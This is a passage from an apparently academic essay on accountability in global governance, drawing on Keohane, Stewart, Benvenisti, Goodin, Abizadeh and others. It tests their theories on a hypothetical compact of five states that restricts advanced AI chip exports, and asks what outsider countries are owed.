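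The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement. In the One World Trust's 2003 ratings, the only systematic comparison that Grant and Keohane cite, overall scores did not differ significantly between multilateral organisations, companies and campaign groups. The sample was small, and half of the criteria concerned outsiders, such as whether they could complain or obtain information. Multilateral bodies may therefore be more accountable to their members than companies and campaign groups are to anyone, but no better at answering to outsiders.

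Grant and Keohane find that only reputation and markets hold companies to account at the global level, and that these work best on companies with a famous brand to protect. Informal networks of national officials are even harder to hold to account, because it is often unclear who delegated power to them and the public sees little of what they do. Their members can question and punish one another, but Grant and Keohane hesitate to call this accountability because the members apply no public standard. These mutual checks also don't protect outsiders if the members collude against them.

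States vary most in how they can be held accountable. Poor countries that rely on aid have to accept supervision from bodies such as the IMF but often evade its demands. Autocracies that can fund themselves, such as North Korea, are very hard to hold accountable. For democracies with many ties abroad, negotiation constraints matter most.

Great powers need less cooperation from others and don't depend on foreign aid. According to Grant and Keohane, they don't depend on markets either. No strong international legal structure governs their conduct, though the World Trade Organization is the main exception. On most issues, the only kinds of external accountability they consistently face are peer and reputational pressure.

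The 2003 Iraq war is Grant and Keohane's example of how little that pressure can achieve. Before the invasion, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate, but it invaded anyway. Governments had no firm consensus on when such a war was legitimate, so the critics had no shared standard to appeal to. The United States also had ample resources, including military force, and its leaders had enough legitimacy at home that foreign criticism did not turn the public against them. Grant and Keohane conclude that the country was largely immune from sanctions. It may still have lost some goodwill, which they count as damage to its reputation, but this did not protect anyone in Iraq.

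Pressure from other governments had somewhat more effect on farm subsidies. By the early 2000s rich countries' subsidies were seven times as large as all official development aid and severely harmed very poor countries. Rich governments had trouble defending them, partly because they had spent years criticising protectionism elsewhere and so had already endorsed the standard their critics applied. The World Trade Organization began, haltingly, to restrict the subsidies. But the critics could also refuse to sign new trade agreements without concessions, which Grant and Keohane acknowledge was a negotiation constraint. It's hard to say how much the criticism would have achieved without the refusal.

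### Stewart's theory of disregard

Stewart agrees with Keohane that global institutions are often all too accountable to the states and economic interests behind them. He therefore thinks that people who call for more accountability in general misdiagnose the problem, which he calls disregard. An institution disregards people when it fails to adequately consider their interests and concerns, and so makes decisions that harm or disadvantage them without justification. Interests are material, such as health or housing, while concerns include values such as dignity and community.

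The remedy is regard, which at a minimum requires decision-makers to examine how a proposal would affect everyone entitled to consideration, weigh the benefits and burdens of the alternatives, and satisfy themselves that the relevant norms justify any harm. It almost never requires one particular outcome. Officials may still approve a dam that displaces a village, but only after finding out what would happen to the villagers and considering other options.

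One of Stewart's examples is the Security Council's decision to list Al-Barakaat, a network that handled money transfers to Somalia, as a suspected financier of terrorism. The network had no procedural rights and learned of the process only after it was over. Freezing its assets also cut off tens of thousands of Somalis from money sent by relatives abroad. These Somalis were not suspected of anything, and even a fair hearing for the network might not have brought their situation to the Council's attention.

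Stewart attributes much of this to specialisation. A body set up to fight terrorism or liberalise trade has little incentive to look for effects outside its mission, and the powerful governments that founded it may prefer that it doesn't. Shifting decisions to the global level also tends to strengthen national executives at the expense of parliaments and courts, where weaker groups sometimes find protection. The same forces have produced strong global regimes for trade and investment and weak ones for the environment and human rights. Stewart calls these gaps structural disregard. They are particularly hard to complain about because no institution is clearly responsible for them.

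Stewart doesn't think everyone affected is entitled to regard. Under a maxim of Roman law, what touches all should be heard and approved by all. Roman lawyers applied it to defined groups, such as the joint guardians of a child, but a global regulator may affect almost anyone. He excludes trivial effects and gives the most weight to serious harm to identifiable people, such as the loss of a home or of the ability to seek asylum. The regulator's mission also matters. If the World Trade Organization ruins a firm by exposing it to foreign competition, it owes the firm no consideration, because its purpose is to promote competition and market norms do not protect firms from competitors.

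This is more usable than a rule that includes everyone affected, but it lets the founders, who write the mission, partly decide whose losses count. If one purpose of the treaty behind the example compact were to keep advanced chips from non-members, the authority could try to give Country A the same answer the World Trade Organization would give the ruined firm. Country A could reply that the harm is too serious to dismiss in this way. Stewart gives no formula for settling such disputes and expects institutions to work them out case by case.

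He also limits the theory to groups and individuals. He recognises that global bodies often disregard weaker states, members or not, but sets this aside because he says it raises significantly different issues. His account of who deserves regard therefore applies more directly to Country A's researchers or patients than to its government. His analysis of the mechanisms is easier to extend to states, because a government also needs to know whether it can demand an answer or only ask for one.

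### Three classes of mechanism

Stewart sorts the ways of influencing a global body into decision rules, accountability mechanisms and other measures that promote regard.

Decision rules determine who takes part in a decision and how votes count. Giving outsiders a vote would be the most direct remedy for disregard, since it would make them insiders. Stewart doubts this will happen often. Members don't want to share power, wider membership may make a specialised body less effective, and it is hard to find someone who can properly represent a large, scattered and poorly organised group.

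Stewart counts a mechanism as accountability only if a specified actor must give an account, a specified holder can require it, and the holder has the authority to impose a sanction or obtain another remedy. Electoral, hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability meet these conditions.

The electoral, hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal mechanisms all begin with a grant of authority or resources. Voters confer an office, a manager assigns work, states set up an organisation and a funder provides money. Whoever made the grant can then demand an account of how it was used and withdraw it if the account is unsatisfactory. Stewart finds that these mechanisms are largely unavailable to the disregarded, who have granted nothing. Campaign groups sometimes get around this by founding or funding their own regulator, as they have done in forestry, but that gives them no power over a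 trade or security body that governments control.

Legal accountability lets a person call an institution to account without having created or funded it, provided the law gives her a right and a court is willing to hear her. Grant and Keohane name the courts as the holders of legal accountability, whereas Stewart gives that position to the party who brings the case. On his view, an outsider with a right to sue is an accountability holder herself, not just someone who benefits when a judge decides to act.

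Powerful states sometimes have their own reasons to allow independent review. A legislature can't watch every agency, so it lets people harmed by an agency's mistakes go to court, and their lawsuits alert it to trouble. Political scientists compare such complaints to a fire alarm. The members of an international body can use a complaints panel in the same way to control their staff. Stewart objects that this can't be the whole explanation, because complainants also vindicate their own rights and reviewers sometimes rule against the wishes of the states that appointed them. The possibility of such rulings helps explain why members more often oppose independent review. Stewart considers legal accountability the most promising of the five for outsiders in bodies that governments dominate, but notes that it is available in only some of those bodies.

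The remaining class includes everything else that makes a body pay attention, such as transparency, opportunities to comment, reason-giving, competition for customers or investors, competition between regulators for users, and the opinions of peers and the public. Outsiders can use these measures but cannot insist on a response. Stewart does not rank these measures below accountability, and thinks they may often do more to correct disregard.

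### Where to draw the line

Stewart's reason for wanting a narrower definition is clearest in markets. A customer who dislikes a company's conduct can stop buying from it, but can't make it explain itself. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and accountability in Stewart's sense requires voice. Keohane had conceded in 2003 that demands for explanation may not matter much in market accountability, but he kept market accountability on his list because investors and consumers can punish effectively.

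Stewart also says that Grant and Keohane's list is inconsistent with their own definition, which gives the accountability holder a right to judge. He seems to me right about markets.

Grant and Keohane hesitate to count informal networks as a form of accountability because the networks' members apply no public standard, but an investor who sells a bond doesn't have to apply one either.

Elections fit Stewart's definition of accountability imperfectly. Voters don't have to follow any standard or give reasons, and politicians usually face no set procedure for explaining their record. Voters differ from dissatisfied customers mainly because they helped to confer the office. The legal scholar Edward Rubin uses a narrower definition, which includes only hierarchical relations and excludes elections. Stewart accepts that people can define accountability in different ways. He defends his own definition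 on practical grounds, arguing that weak and vulnerable people suffer most from disregard and so have the most reason to care whether they have a right to an answer or only a chance of influence.

The choice affects whether a public rebuke counts as accountability. Suppose the members of the Financial Action Task Force publicly criticise a member state for lax controls on money laundering. For Grant and Keohane this is peer accountability, and also reputational accountability if the wider public notices. The members share a standard, they have information about the state's conduct, and the state may lose some cooperation because of the criticism.

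Under Stewart's scheme, the answer depends on where the criticism came from. The Task Force's members review one another's performance, and he counts such reviews as supervisory accountability. If the same governments made the same criticism in a joint press statement outside a review, under his test it would be peer influence. The wording and the damage to the state's reputation could be identical, but the state has to answer its fellow members only in the review.

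In both versions, any right to an answer belongs to the other members. A fraud victim in a non-member country may benefit from the rebuke, but the state doesn't have to account to her. If Country B publicly rebuked a member of the compact over a dangerous training run, Grant and Keohane could call it an attempt at peer accountability, whose success would depend on whether the member accepted the standard and suffered for breaching it. Stewart would call it an attempt at influence, and Country B would still have no right to a reply. Stewart's list is better for working out what an outsider still lacks, but Grant and Keohane's wider list is probably better for predicting how a government will behave, since governments respond to pressure that nobody has a right to apply.

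### Administrative law without review

This classification is a problem for global administrative law because three of its main procedures, transparency, opportunities to comment and reason-giving, are not accountability by Stewart's test, even in combination. They would be part of a robust system of legal accountability if combined with review by an independent court or tribunal. Most global bodies have no such reviewer, so Stewart asks whether the three procedures could amount to administrative law without one.

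Stewart answers cautiously that they might, and expects many domestic lawyers to regard this as heresy. In England and other common law countries, courts reviewed official action long before agencies had regular procedures, and many of those procedures developed to make review effective. But he also cites Jerry Mashaw's history of nineteenth-century American administration, in which officials developed regular procedures and remedies even though judicial review was at best occasional.

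The procedures also reinforce one another. Officials who must publish reasons have an incentive to address the comments they receive, and anyone can then compare the reasons with the objections. Stewart adds that global regulators need national agencies, companies and other international bodies to adopt their rules. These adopters may look at how a regulator made a rule before they accept it, which serves as an informal review.

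This informal review is only as strong as the regulator's need for others to cooperate. The reviewers are the bodies that adopt the rule, and they may have no interest in the people it harms. The review does little to constrain a group of powerful states that can carry out its decisions through its own agencies. Stewart acknowledges that the procedures are less common or missing in fields such as security.

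Publishing information doesn't guarantee that outsiders can use it. Buchanan and Keohane, as Stewart reports, say it must be available at reasonable cost and "properly integrated and interpreted" for the public. If the institution does all of that work, outsiders depend on the body they are trying to judge, so they need independent experts to check and explain the evidence. Such experts have no authority to punish anyone and would not be accountability holders in Stewart's sense, but they could still help a court, a funder or a government recognise a failure it would otherwise miss.

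Zaring (2014), in *Response to Richard Stewart, "Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance"*, is sympathetic to the GAL programme but asks how serious disregard is, and compared with what. Using aircraft safety as an example, he asks why it wouldn't be enough to involve only manufacturers, engineers and officials, almost all from twelve countries, in regulating it. Passengers and human rights groups have very little interest in the rulemaking as long as it produces good outcomes, and they seldom comment when the American aviation regulator invites them to. Procedures for people who don't want them could slow down cooperation that works. He considers the case for taking account of people in developing countries "quite strong", but wonders whether this has to come before any further progress.

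The aircraft example is persuasive partly because passengers and regulators want much the same thing. Silence is weaker evidence where the interests of regulators and those affected differ. Stewart reports that when the Basel Committee invited comments on its bank rules, large banks sent most of them and campaign groups took no substantial part, although consumers had an enormous collective stake. The groups may have lacked the money or expertise to respond, or put their effort into other causes. Somalis who depended on Al-Barakaat cared about the decision that froze their relatives' money.

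Zaring's question about the alternative is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can want different things from the same institution. Country A would gain from a procedure that let it contest each refusal of chips. Country B wants the compact to control dangerous training runs, and could be worse off if the procedure delayed those controls or drove members out.

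## Why outsiders might have a claim: trusteeship, affected interests and coercion

Being harmed does not by itself entitle someone to an answer from whoever caused the harm. Stewart gives the example of a firm ruined by foreign competition. Country A therefore needs an argument that the compact's five governments owe it something. Theorists have offered at least three such arguments. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti derives a duty to foreigners from the purpose of sovereignty. The philosopher Robert Goodin holds that people affected by a decision should have a vote on it, and the political theorist Arash Abizadeh holds that people subject to coercion are owed a justification for it. A government that accepted one of these arguments could still reject outsiders who would have a claim under another argument.

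### Sovereigns as trustees

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from other properties by rivers or deserts. He thinks a state today is more like the owner of a small apartment in a high-rise with two hundred families and no way to move out. The analogy explains why the question of outsiders' claims has become urgent, but it doesn't prove that states owe each other anything.

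Benvenisti has three arguments for this, which he summarises in *AJIL Symposium*, an online discussion of the article on the law blog Opinio Juris. One starts from self-determination, which people value because it lets them control their own lives. But foreign governments now shape those lives through everyday regulation, and the people affected can't take part meaningfully, either directly or through their own governments. If every state consults only its own citizens, self-determination undermines the control that made it valuable. A government could accept all this and still reply that it is responsible only for its own people's control over their lives. To answer that, the argument also needs the premise that whoever claims the right to self-determination must respect it in others.

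Another argument is that if all individuals have equal moral worth, a government that acts for only some of them treats equals differently and must be able to justify this to those it leaves out. Benvenisti accepts that a government may have good reasons to put its citizens first.

His remaining argument is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others out of part of it owes them an explanation. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, traces this idea to Cicero's comparison of the world to a theatre, where people have a right to their seats only while the show lasts. The argument fits oil or farmland better than computer chips, which companies design and make. Country A would probably do better to rely on equal moral worth.

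Benvenisti derives several duties from these grounds. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and must give the people it affects a voice, though it need not give foreigners a vote. It must also accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe even when it loses something. These duties bind legislatures, executives and courts whether or not other states reciprocate.

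Under the compact, what the five governments owe outsiders would depend largely on what counts as costless. Suppose a hospital in Country A wants a few chips to run an existing diagnostic system, and pays for inspectors to check how it uses them. The governments would gain very little by refusing, so they should probably agree. If a laboratory in Country A wants enough chips for a training run above the threshold, the governments would bear some of the risk. They would have to hear the laboratory and weigh its interests, but could then refuse.

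Benvenisti's theory places duties on sovereigns, so Country A would have to direct its claim to the five governments, not to the authority they created. The governments could hardly escape their duty by delegating the decision. He also thinks the law already contains parts of the theory, such as the doctrine that a state must not abuse its rights and the rules on passage through straits. The final summary of his research project, published by CORDIS as *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, goes further and concludes that existing law imposes duties to outsiders even though the idea behind them isn't recognized in law. Other lawyers deny that states owe outsiders anything they have not consented to.

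### Objections to trusteeship

Christopher McCrudden, a human rights lawyer, sympathises with the idea of duties across borders but doubts that Benvenisti has found their source. In *AJIL Symposium*, he tests the theory on Britain's debate about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. British politicians who defy the European court over prisoners' votes may encourage governments with far worse records. He thinks more ordinary reasons for taking that into account might be enough, such as Britain's interest in stable neighbours, its promise when it joined the convention, or its membership of a European community. Country A could make less use of these reasons. The five governments have promised it nothing and share no special community with it, so it would have to persuade them that hearing it was in their own interest.

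McCrudden mainly objects that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth. This leaves the content of the duty unclear, because someone who believes that God made everyone in his image may draw different conclusions about how to treat strangers from someone who bases equal worth on something else. McCrudden also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever granted states their territory on conditions. This second objection damages only the argument about the earth, which Benvenisti could perhaps restate as a claim about what would justify exclusive territory, regardless of history.

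The duties may also be less minimal than they look. McCrudden points out that they extend to any decision that may harm someone abroad, not just to past wrongs or basic human rights. Each duty is light, but a finance ministry would have to consider foreigners in almost everything it did. Every state would also owe these duties, so Haiti would owe them to citizens of the United States. McCrudden worries that this could revive something like colonial control over weak states, and he sees paternalism in Benvenisti's suggestion that such states may not be best served by clinging to nineteenth-century sovereignty.

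In the same discussion, Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* considers an "international impact statement", modelled on the environmental assessments that American agencies have to prepare. The post argues that the executive would resist the extra work, above all in the departments of state, defence and homeland security, which have traditionally escaped such requirements. An impact statement for chip controls would probably meet the same resistance. But the post adds that foreigners already have a voice in Washington, because foreign companies and governments hire lobbyists and campaign groups take up other causes. This helps somewhat if a country can pay for a lobbyist, but less if it can't and no campaign group has taken up its cause. Nobody in Washington has to listen in either case, so this falls short of what Benvenisti means by a duty.

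Several contributors to a 2015 issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* objected to the word "trustee", and Benvenisti's reply in that issue reports their case fully. Andrew Fitzmaurice showed that humanitarian trusteeship had served the economic interests of empires. Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist on whom Benvenisti partly relies, defended European settlement on land that its inhabitants supposedly did not need, on the grounds that the earth belongs to mankind. The powers that divided Africa at Berlin in 1885 also professed concern for the well-being of its peoples. The five governments could easily use the same language and say they hold dangerous technology in trust for everyone, including Country A.

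Benvenisti answers that people impose the duties of a trustee on someone because they lack confidence in him. "We should not trust our trustees", he writes, and the trustee therefore has the burden of showing that it serves the beneficiary. He prefers "trusteeship" to "stewardship" because the bad history of trusteeship warns people about abuse. The theory is also meant to limit power by giving foreigners a voice in a powerful state's decisions without giving that state a licence to intervene in theirs. This is a good reply as long as the beneficiary can demand an account. If the five governments call themselves trustees but hear nobody, they are not fulfilling a trustee's duties.

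### The International Court's trustees of humanity

The International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations in respect of climate change. It described fairness between generations as an expression of the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", whose task is to preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

The Court treats generations as trustees for people not yet born, whereas Benvenisti treats states as trustees for foreigners alive now. The Court also gave the idea a modest legal role, in which fairness between generations guides the interpretation of rules that already apply but cannot displace or go beyond them. States must give due regard to future generations when they carry out their existing duties under treaties and customary law.

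Those existing duties do reach across borders. The law the Court applied included the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and the duty to cooperate in protecting it. But *Caution and Silence* points out that the Court left a large gap by not saying whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad whom its emissions harm.

Some lawyers read the opinion more boldly. Jahn and Suchantke, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, say it requires states to justify how they use their freedom to emit greenhouse gases, and they read it as treating sovereignty as trusteeship of the climate. Benvenisti's May 2026 essay, *Trustees of Humanity: From Juridical Metaphor to Legal Concept*, argues that the Court supported his theory by rejecting a purely domestic view of what states are responsible for and by requiring them to have regard for others, according to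 the abstract on International Law Reporter (2026). He also says that the Court developed the theory in ways he had not foreseen, and that trusteeship can settle when states' obligations over emissions arise, which the Court left open.

The opinion helps Country B more than Country A. Country B fears harm that crosses a border, which resembles the harm the Court was discussing. But an AI accident might not damage the environment, and the Court didn't discuss other kinds of risk. Country A complains that it can't buy something, and nothing in the Court's remarks about trustees suggests that a state must share its technology.

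### A say for everyone affected

Trusteeship leaves the decision with the sovereign, but the all-affected principle, at least in its original form, does not. As Fung and Gray (2024) state it in *The All-Affected Principle*, people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The argument is that democracy exists so that people can protect their interests in matters decided collectively, and that citizenship is the wrong test of who should take part because a decision can affect those interests on either side of a border.

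Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends this against the view that democracy takes existing communities as given. If that view were right, he says, a community in which one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one in which every adult could, and campaigners for women's suffrage would have been mistaken to appeal to democracy. He concludes that democratic principles must bear on who belongs to the electorate.

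But the voters have to be chosen before a decision is made, and nobody knows until afterwards whom it will affect. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, a formulation he first published in 2007. This brings in nearly everybody on earth. He accepts including too many people because he assumes that those with no interest at stake will vote at random and won't change the result. The natural conclusion is one worldwide electorate. He concedes that the existing system of states may make this politically impossible, and that it may even be undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited.

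Grant and Keohane regard this kind of conclusion as a reason to reject the premise. Their petrol buyer could claim a place in OPEC's deliberations, and everyone who pays interest might likewise want a seat at the Federal Reserve. Because there is no global public to set the boundaries of participation, they suggest defining more narrowly who is affected in particular cases, such as the people subject to a transnational organisation's rule, or the public of one region. Country A's buyers are in much the same position as the petrol buyer, since they need a product whose supply a group of states controls.

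Defenders of the principle have replied by changing what it requires. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the democratic theorist Mark Warren restricts it to essential interests, meaning people's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own lives. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger the claim. Someone who loses access to food, schooling or security has a strong claim, while someone who can't get into a new film has none worth considering. Warren also distinguishes having a say from having a vote. A say can come through legal standing, an advocacy group, public argument or protest. On this version, most petrol buyers have a weak claim on OPEC and none has a right to a seat, while a fishing village that can't work without diesel deserves some kind of hearing.

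Terry Macdonald and Kate Macdonald made a related reply in *Non-Electoral Accountability in Global Politics* (2006). They would look for public power, whoever holds it, meaning roughly the power to constrain people's control over their own lives in ways that call for public justification. They studied the global garment industry, where brands and factory owners can have such power over workers who never elected them. They argue that democratic control requires people to be able to see how power is used and to penalize those who misuse it, and that institutions other than elections could sometimes make both possible. This answers the worry about the boundaries of an electorate, since nobody has to draw up a list of voters. But someone still has to decide who speaks for the affected people, and a union or campaign group may have interests of its own.

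Goodin is more specific about institutions in his own chapter of the Fung and Gray volume, where he proposes a higher tier of government with authority only over matters that cross borders. Everyone affected would have one vote for its representatives. He justifies equal votes on the grounds that the tier would handle a range of matters, so a person with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another. He admits that this reasoning fails for a single-purpose body, such as a water board, where some people always have more to lose. The compact's authority is also a single-purpose body, so votes would need to be weighted by people's stakes, and Goodin warns that people who are asked how much they have at stake will exaggerate.

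### Subjection to coercion

A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a political authority subjects to its power. Abizadeh applied it to migration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He starts from the view, which most democrats share, that a state may coerce people only if it can justify this to them through institutions in which they can take part. He then argues that border controls coerce foreigners, because states use guards and legal penalties to keep them out by force or the threat of force. He concludes that a state has no right to decide alone how to control its borders and owes foreigners a part in the decision.

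David Miller's *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) disputes the second step. Miller distinguishes coercion, which forces a person to do a particular thing, from prevention, which closes off one option and leaves others open. A robber who demands a wallet coerces his victim, but a state that turns a migrant away normally only prevents him from living in one country, because he can stay at home or try another. Miller sees a democratic say as the remedy for coercion, so a person has no claim to one when a state closes off a single option and a decent range remains. This argument depends on the remaining options, so it has little force against a refugee with nowhere safe to go.

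Goodin describes a related test, the all-subjected principle, under which the people bound by a law should have a say in making it. In *Democratically Binding* he explains that a law binds someone if it is addressed to her, if the authorities judge her conduct by it, and if some kind of force backs it. This test gives the petrol buyer no say in OPEC's decisions on oil, because they don't tell her to do anything. The test is somewhat broader than it sounds, because states increasingly write laws that apply to foreigners abroad. Many claim the right to prosecute anyone who forges their currency or plans terrorism, wherever it happens. In his 2024 chapter, Goodin concludes that a great many foreigners should have a vote at least on such laws.

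Other writers define subjection more broadly. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whom Benvenisti cites, would include everyone subject to a structure of governance that sets the ground rules for how they deal with one another. David Dyzenhaus, in the 2015 journal issue, holds that when a state exercises sovereign power over someone's important interests, it thereby claims authority over that person. This would include almost everyone covered by the all-affected principle, and it is hard to accept in every case. A state that licenses a polluting factory near its border claims no authority over the villagers on the other side, and that is part of their complaint, because the state didn't consider them at all.

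### Is a refusal to sell chips coercion?

The compact's export ban is a law with penalties, but it applies only to sellers in the five member states. A laboratory in Country A that tries to order chips breaks no rule and faces no fine. By Goodin's test, the ban binds the manufacturer and not the laboratory. If the five governments also punished traders in Country A who bought chips elsewhere and resold them, those traders would be subject to the compact's law and could claim a say in it, but the laboratory still could not.

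Abizadeh's reasoning gives Country A slightly more support. If a manufacturer didn't want to sell, no one would be using force to deprive the laboratory of anything. Here, the manufacturer may be eager to sell, but customs officers stop the shipment. The five governments use force to stop a willing buyer and seller from trading, much as a border guard may keep a migrant from an employer who wants to hire him. If border control coerces the migrant, one can reasonably argue that the ban coerces the buyer. However, the guard uses force against the migrant's own body, while the customs officer acts only on the seller and the goods.

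Miller's distinction suggests the opposite conclusion. A flat ban closes off one option and doesn't force Country A to do anything, so it looks like prevention. But this depends on Country A's other options. It might rent computing power, buy older chips or build its own, though building its own could take a very long time in such a concentrated industry. If frontier AI remains one useful technology among many, Country A keeps a decent range of options. If hospitals, schools and most industries come to depend on it, the ban would start to resemble the refugee's case.

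The judgement changes again if the ban has conditions, as in Belfield's proposal to let only certified states import chips. If a compact's members denied Country A chips unless it adopted their licensing rules, they would be pressing it to do a particular thing, which is much closer to what Miller means by coercion. Although a conditional ban is in one way more generous, since Country A can get the chips, it gives Country A a better claim to a say in the conditions.

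Whether such a condition is a threat or an offer depends partly on what Country A was already entitled to. Withholding something it had no right to would not be a threat. Trade law may give it such a right. Benvenisti mentions a World Trade Organization ruling, adopted in 2012, that China had accepted limits on its control over its natural resources when it joined, and so could not restrict exports of certain raw materials. If the five governments had made similar commitments to Country A, the ban would take away something it was already entitled to. But trade agreements contain exceptions for national security, which the five would certainly invoke. The argument also depends on a promise, so countries outside the trade organisation could not use it.

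A flat refusal to sell chips to Country A is probably not coercion, but a refusal to sell unless it meets certain conditions may be. This is awkward for anyone who thinks only coercion creates a claim, because Country A could lose far more from the flat refusal.

### Where the three grounds disagree

| Outsider | Trusteeship | All affected | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, refused chips | A hearing, and chips where supplying them costs the members nothing | A say that grows with what its people lose | Probably nothing under a flat ban; possibly a say in the terms of a conditional one |
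| Country B, exposed to risk | A hearing, and some costly precautions if the danger is catastrophic | A strong claim, because an accident could threaten lives | Nothing, unless the compact also makes rules for it |
| Country C, listed | A hearing, and correction of mistakes | A claim that depends on what others do with the list | A claim if the listing is meant to force it to cooperate |

Disagreement is widest over Country B. It could suffer the worst harm of the three, but it has no claim under the coercion principle because nobody has ordered it to do anything. Warren criticizes the all-subjected principle on these grounds: he thinks it captures one important way of being affected but can't account for the many other ways people now depend on one another. Someone who holds to coercion can reply that Country B wants protection from an accident, which it may be owed under rules about harm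 even if it has no right to help write the compact. That reply is plausible for a factory that leaks a known poison. It is less convincing when the members alone decide how much risk is acceptable and Country B can't see how they judged it.

Country C's position depends on the purpose of the list. The word "non-cooperating" suggests that the authority wants something from Country C, and if banks or suppliers cut off listed states, Country C faces pressure to do a specific thing. That is coercion on Miller's definition, even though others carry it out. If the authority only publishes an assessment that nobody acts on, Country C is not coerced and is hardly affected. Trusteeship would still require the five governments to hear Country C, and they could correct a factual error with almost no effort.

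Trusteeship is the only one of the three grounds that gives every country something, but it gives the least. Under it, the five governments could hear all three countries, consider their views in good faith and still change nothing. A state with no other leverage could still gain more from a modest duty that powerful governments might accept than from a claim to a vote that they will never accept.

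### Which public should the compact answer to?

These arguments leave open who should speak for the outsiders. In *The Pluralism of Global Administrative Law* (2006), Krisch argues that three publics compete to be the constituency of any global regulator. They are the citizens of each state, acting through their own parliament and courts (national), the community of states (international), and individuals everywhere, whatever their government (cosmopolitan).

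Each of these three publics has a reasonable claim and a serious defect. National publics have working institutions, but the voters of the five member states have little reason to protect Country A. Grant and Keohane add that relying on democracy at home could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, since rich countries are more often democratic. The community of states includes Countries A, B and C, but it counts governments, some of which don't represent their people. The cosmopolitan public would include everyone, but it isn't organised, and the campaign groups that speak for it are unelected.

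Krisch doesn't think any of the three should have the final word. He prefers an order in which institutions that answer to different publics can challenge one another and none is permanently above the rest. Disagreement then acts as a check, though it can also delay a decision that everyone needs. In the compact, a member's parliament might defend the chip ban, a majority of the world's governments might condemn it, and a group that campaigns on AI safety might want it tightened for the sake of people in every country.

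The outsiders also do not form a single public, because Country A and Country B want different things from the compact. Benvenisti observes that rich economies generally have similar preferences, while developing countries have more diverse ones, which leaves developing countries open to divide-and-rule tactics. The five governments might take Country C off the list in return for its silence about chips, and they could then accurately say that they had listened to an outsider.

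## Two rejections: consent is enough, and procedure protects the powerful

The compact's five governments could decline to choose among trusteeship, affected interests and coercion. They could say that they have promised Countries A, B and C nothing, and that international law leaves them free to choose their trading partners. Critics who write from the standpoint of developing countries would instead warn Country A to be careful even if the five offered it a hearing, because the hearing might do more for the compact's reputation than for Country A.

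### What a treaty can do to states outside it

The consent position starts from a rule of treaty law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The parties must also intend to create the obligation or right. The outside state must accept an obligation expressly in writing, but the law presumes that it agrees to a right unless it indicates otherwise. A treaty rule can also come to bind outside states as customary law if states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires it.

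This rule gives outsiders considerable protection. A treaty among the five governments can't oblige Country A to license its own training runs. The authority may list Country C as non-cooperating, but Country C has no legal duty to cooperate. A defender of consent can fairly say that weak states have no better legal protection, and that judges would weaken it if they began to find duties nobody had accepted. Such rulings might give Country A a right to a hearing, but they might also oblige it to report to the authority on its own laboratories.

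But the rule covers only legal rights and duties, and most of what Country A stands to lose is neither. In 1985 the United States imposed a general trade embargo on Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. The embargo was unlawful only because the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956. Without a similar commitment, Country A would have trouble showing that a refusal to sell it chips broke any rule.

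The consent position also gives reason to doubt that global regulators have created a new problem. In *Introduction*, their opening essay to a set of articles on GAL, Krisch and Kingsbury (2006) describe the view from classical international law, which rests on agreement between states. Global governance may look like little more than additional legal instruments, some with stronger enforcement, and some changes in how states make treaties. On that view, a government that dislikes an arrangement can stay out of it, and existing law already covers the consequences. Krisch and Kingsbury think this view misses deeper changes. It seems to miss, for example, that a country can be harmed by staying out. Country A can't buy chips because it didn't join the compact.

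### Voters, bargaining and secrecy

Defenders of consent also need a reason to keep the law as it is, and they often appeal to domestic democracy. The American lawyer Jack Goldsmith argued in *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty* (2003) that democratic institutions exist to make leaders follow their constituents' wishes. In his view, leaders may help foreigners when voters want them to, but they have no mandate to sacrifice voters' interests for people who never elected them. A minister who relaxed the chip ban after a moving presentation by Country A would still have to explain any resulting accident to her own electorate.

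This is a strong argument against making the minister give foreigners' interests equal weight, but a weaker one against making her listen to them. Company directors answer to shareholders but must still obey pollution laws that protect the neighbours. A duty to hear Country A and give it reasons would take some officials' time and perhaps cause some delay, but the minister could still decide in the voters' favour.

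The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a different doubt in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999). He thought democracy requires, among other things, that ordinary people control government decisions. Even in established democracies, citizens have little control over foreign policy, because the issues are remote and officials settle most of them. Citizens have even less control over an international body, because each person's influence shrinks as the population grows. People also accept losing a decision less readily when they share little with the winners. Dahl expected such bodies to remain systems of bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites. He thought some of them worth having anyway, but saw no reason to call them democratic to make them look legitimate.

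Dahl's doubts are a strong objection to Goodin's proposal of a vote for everyone affected, but they don't apply to a right to reasons or to a hearing, because nobody has to call either one democracy. They are also a problem for the consent position. If voters barely control foreign policy, the five governments can't rely much on their voters' authority to justify refusing to hear anyone else.

Security officials have a more practical objection. If the authority suspects a secret training run, notice and a comment period would give the developer time to move the hardware. Negotiators also need to make offers that they can later withdraw, which is difficult in public. Kingsbury and colleagues accept that confidentiality, flexibility and speed might justify lighter procedure for international decisions. They add that one could also argue for stricter procedure, because global policymaking is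 more opaque than domestic policymaking and no parliament oversees it.

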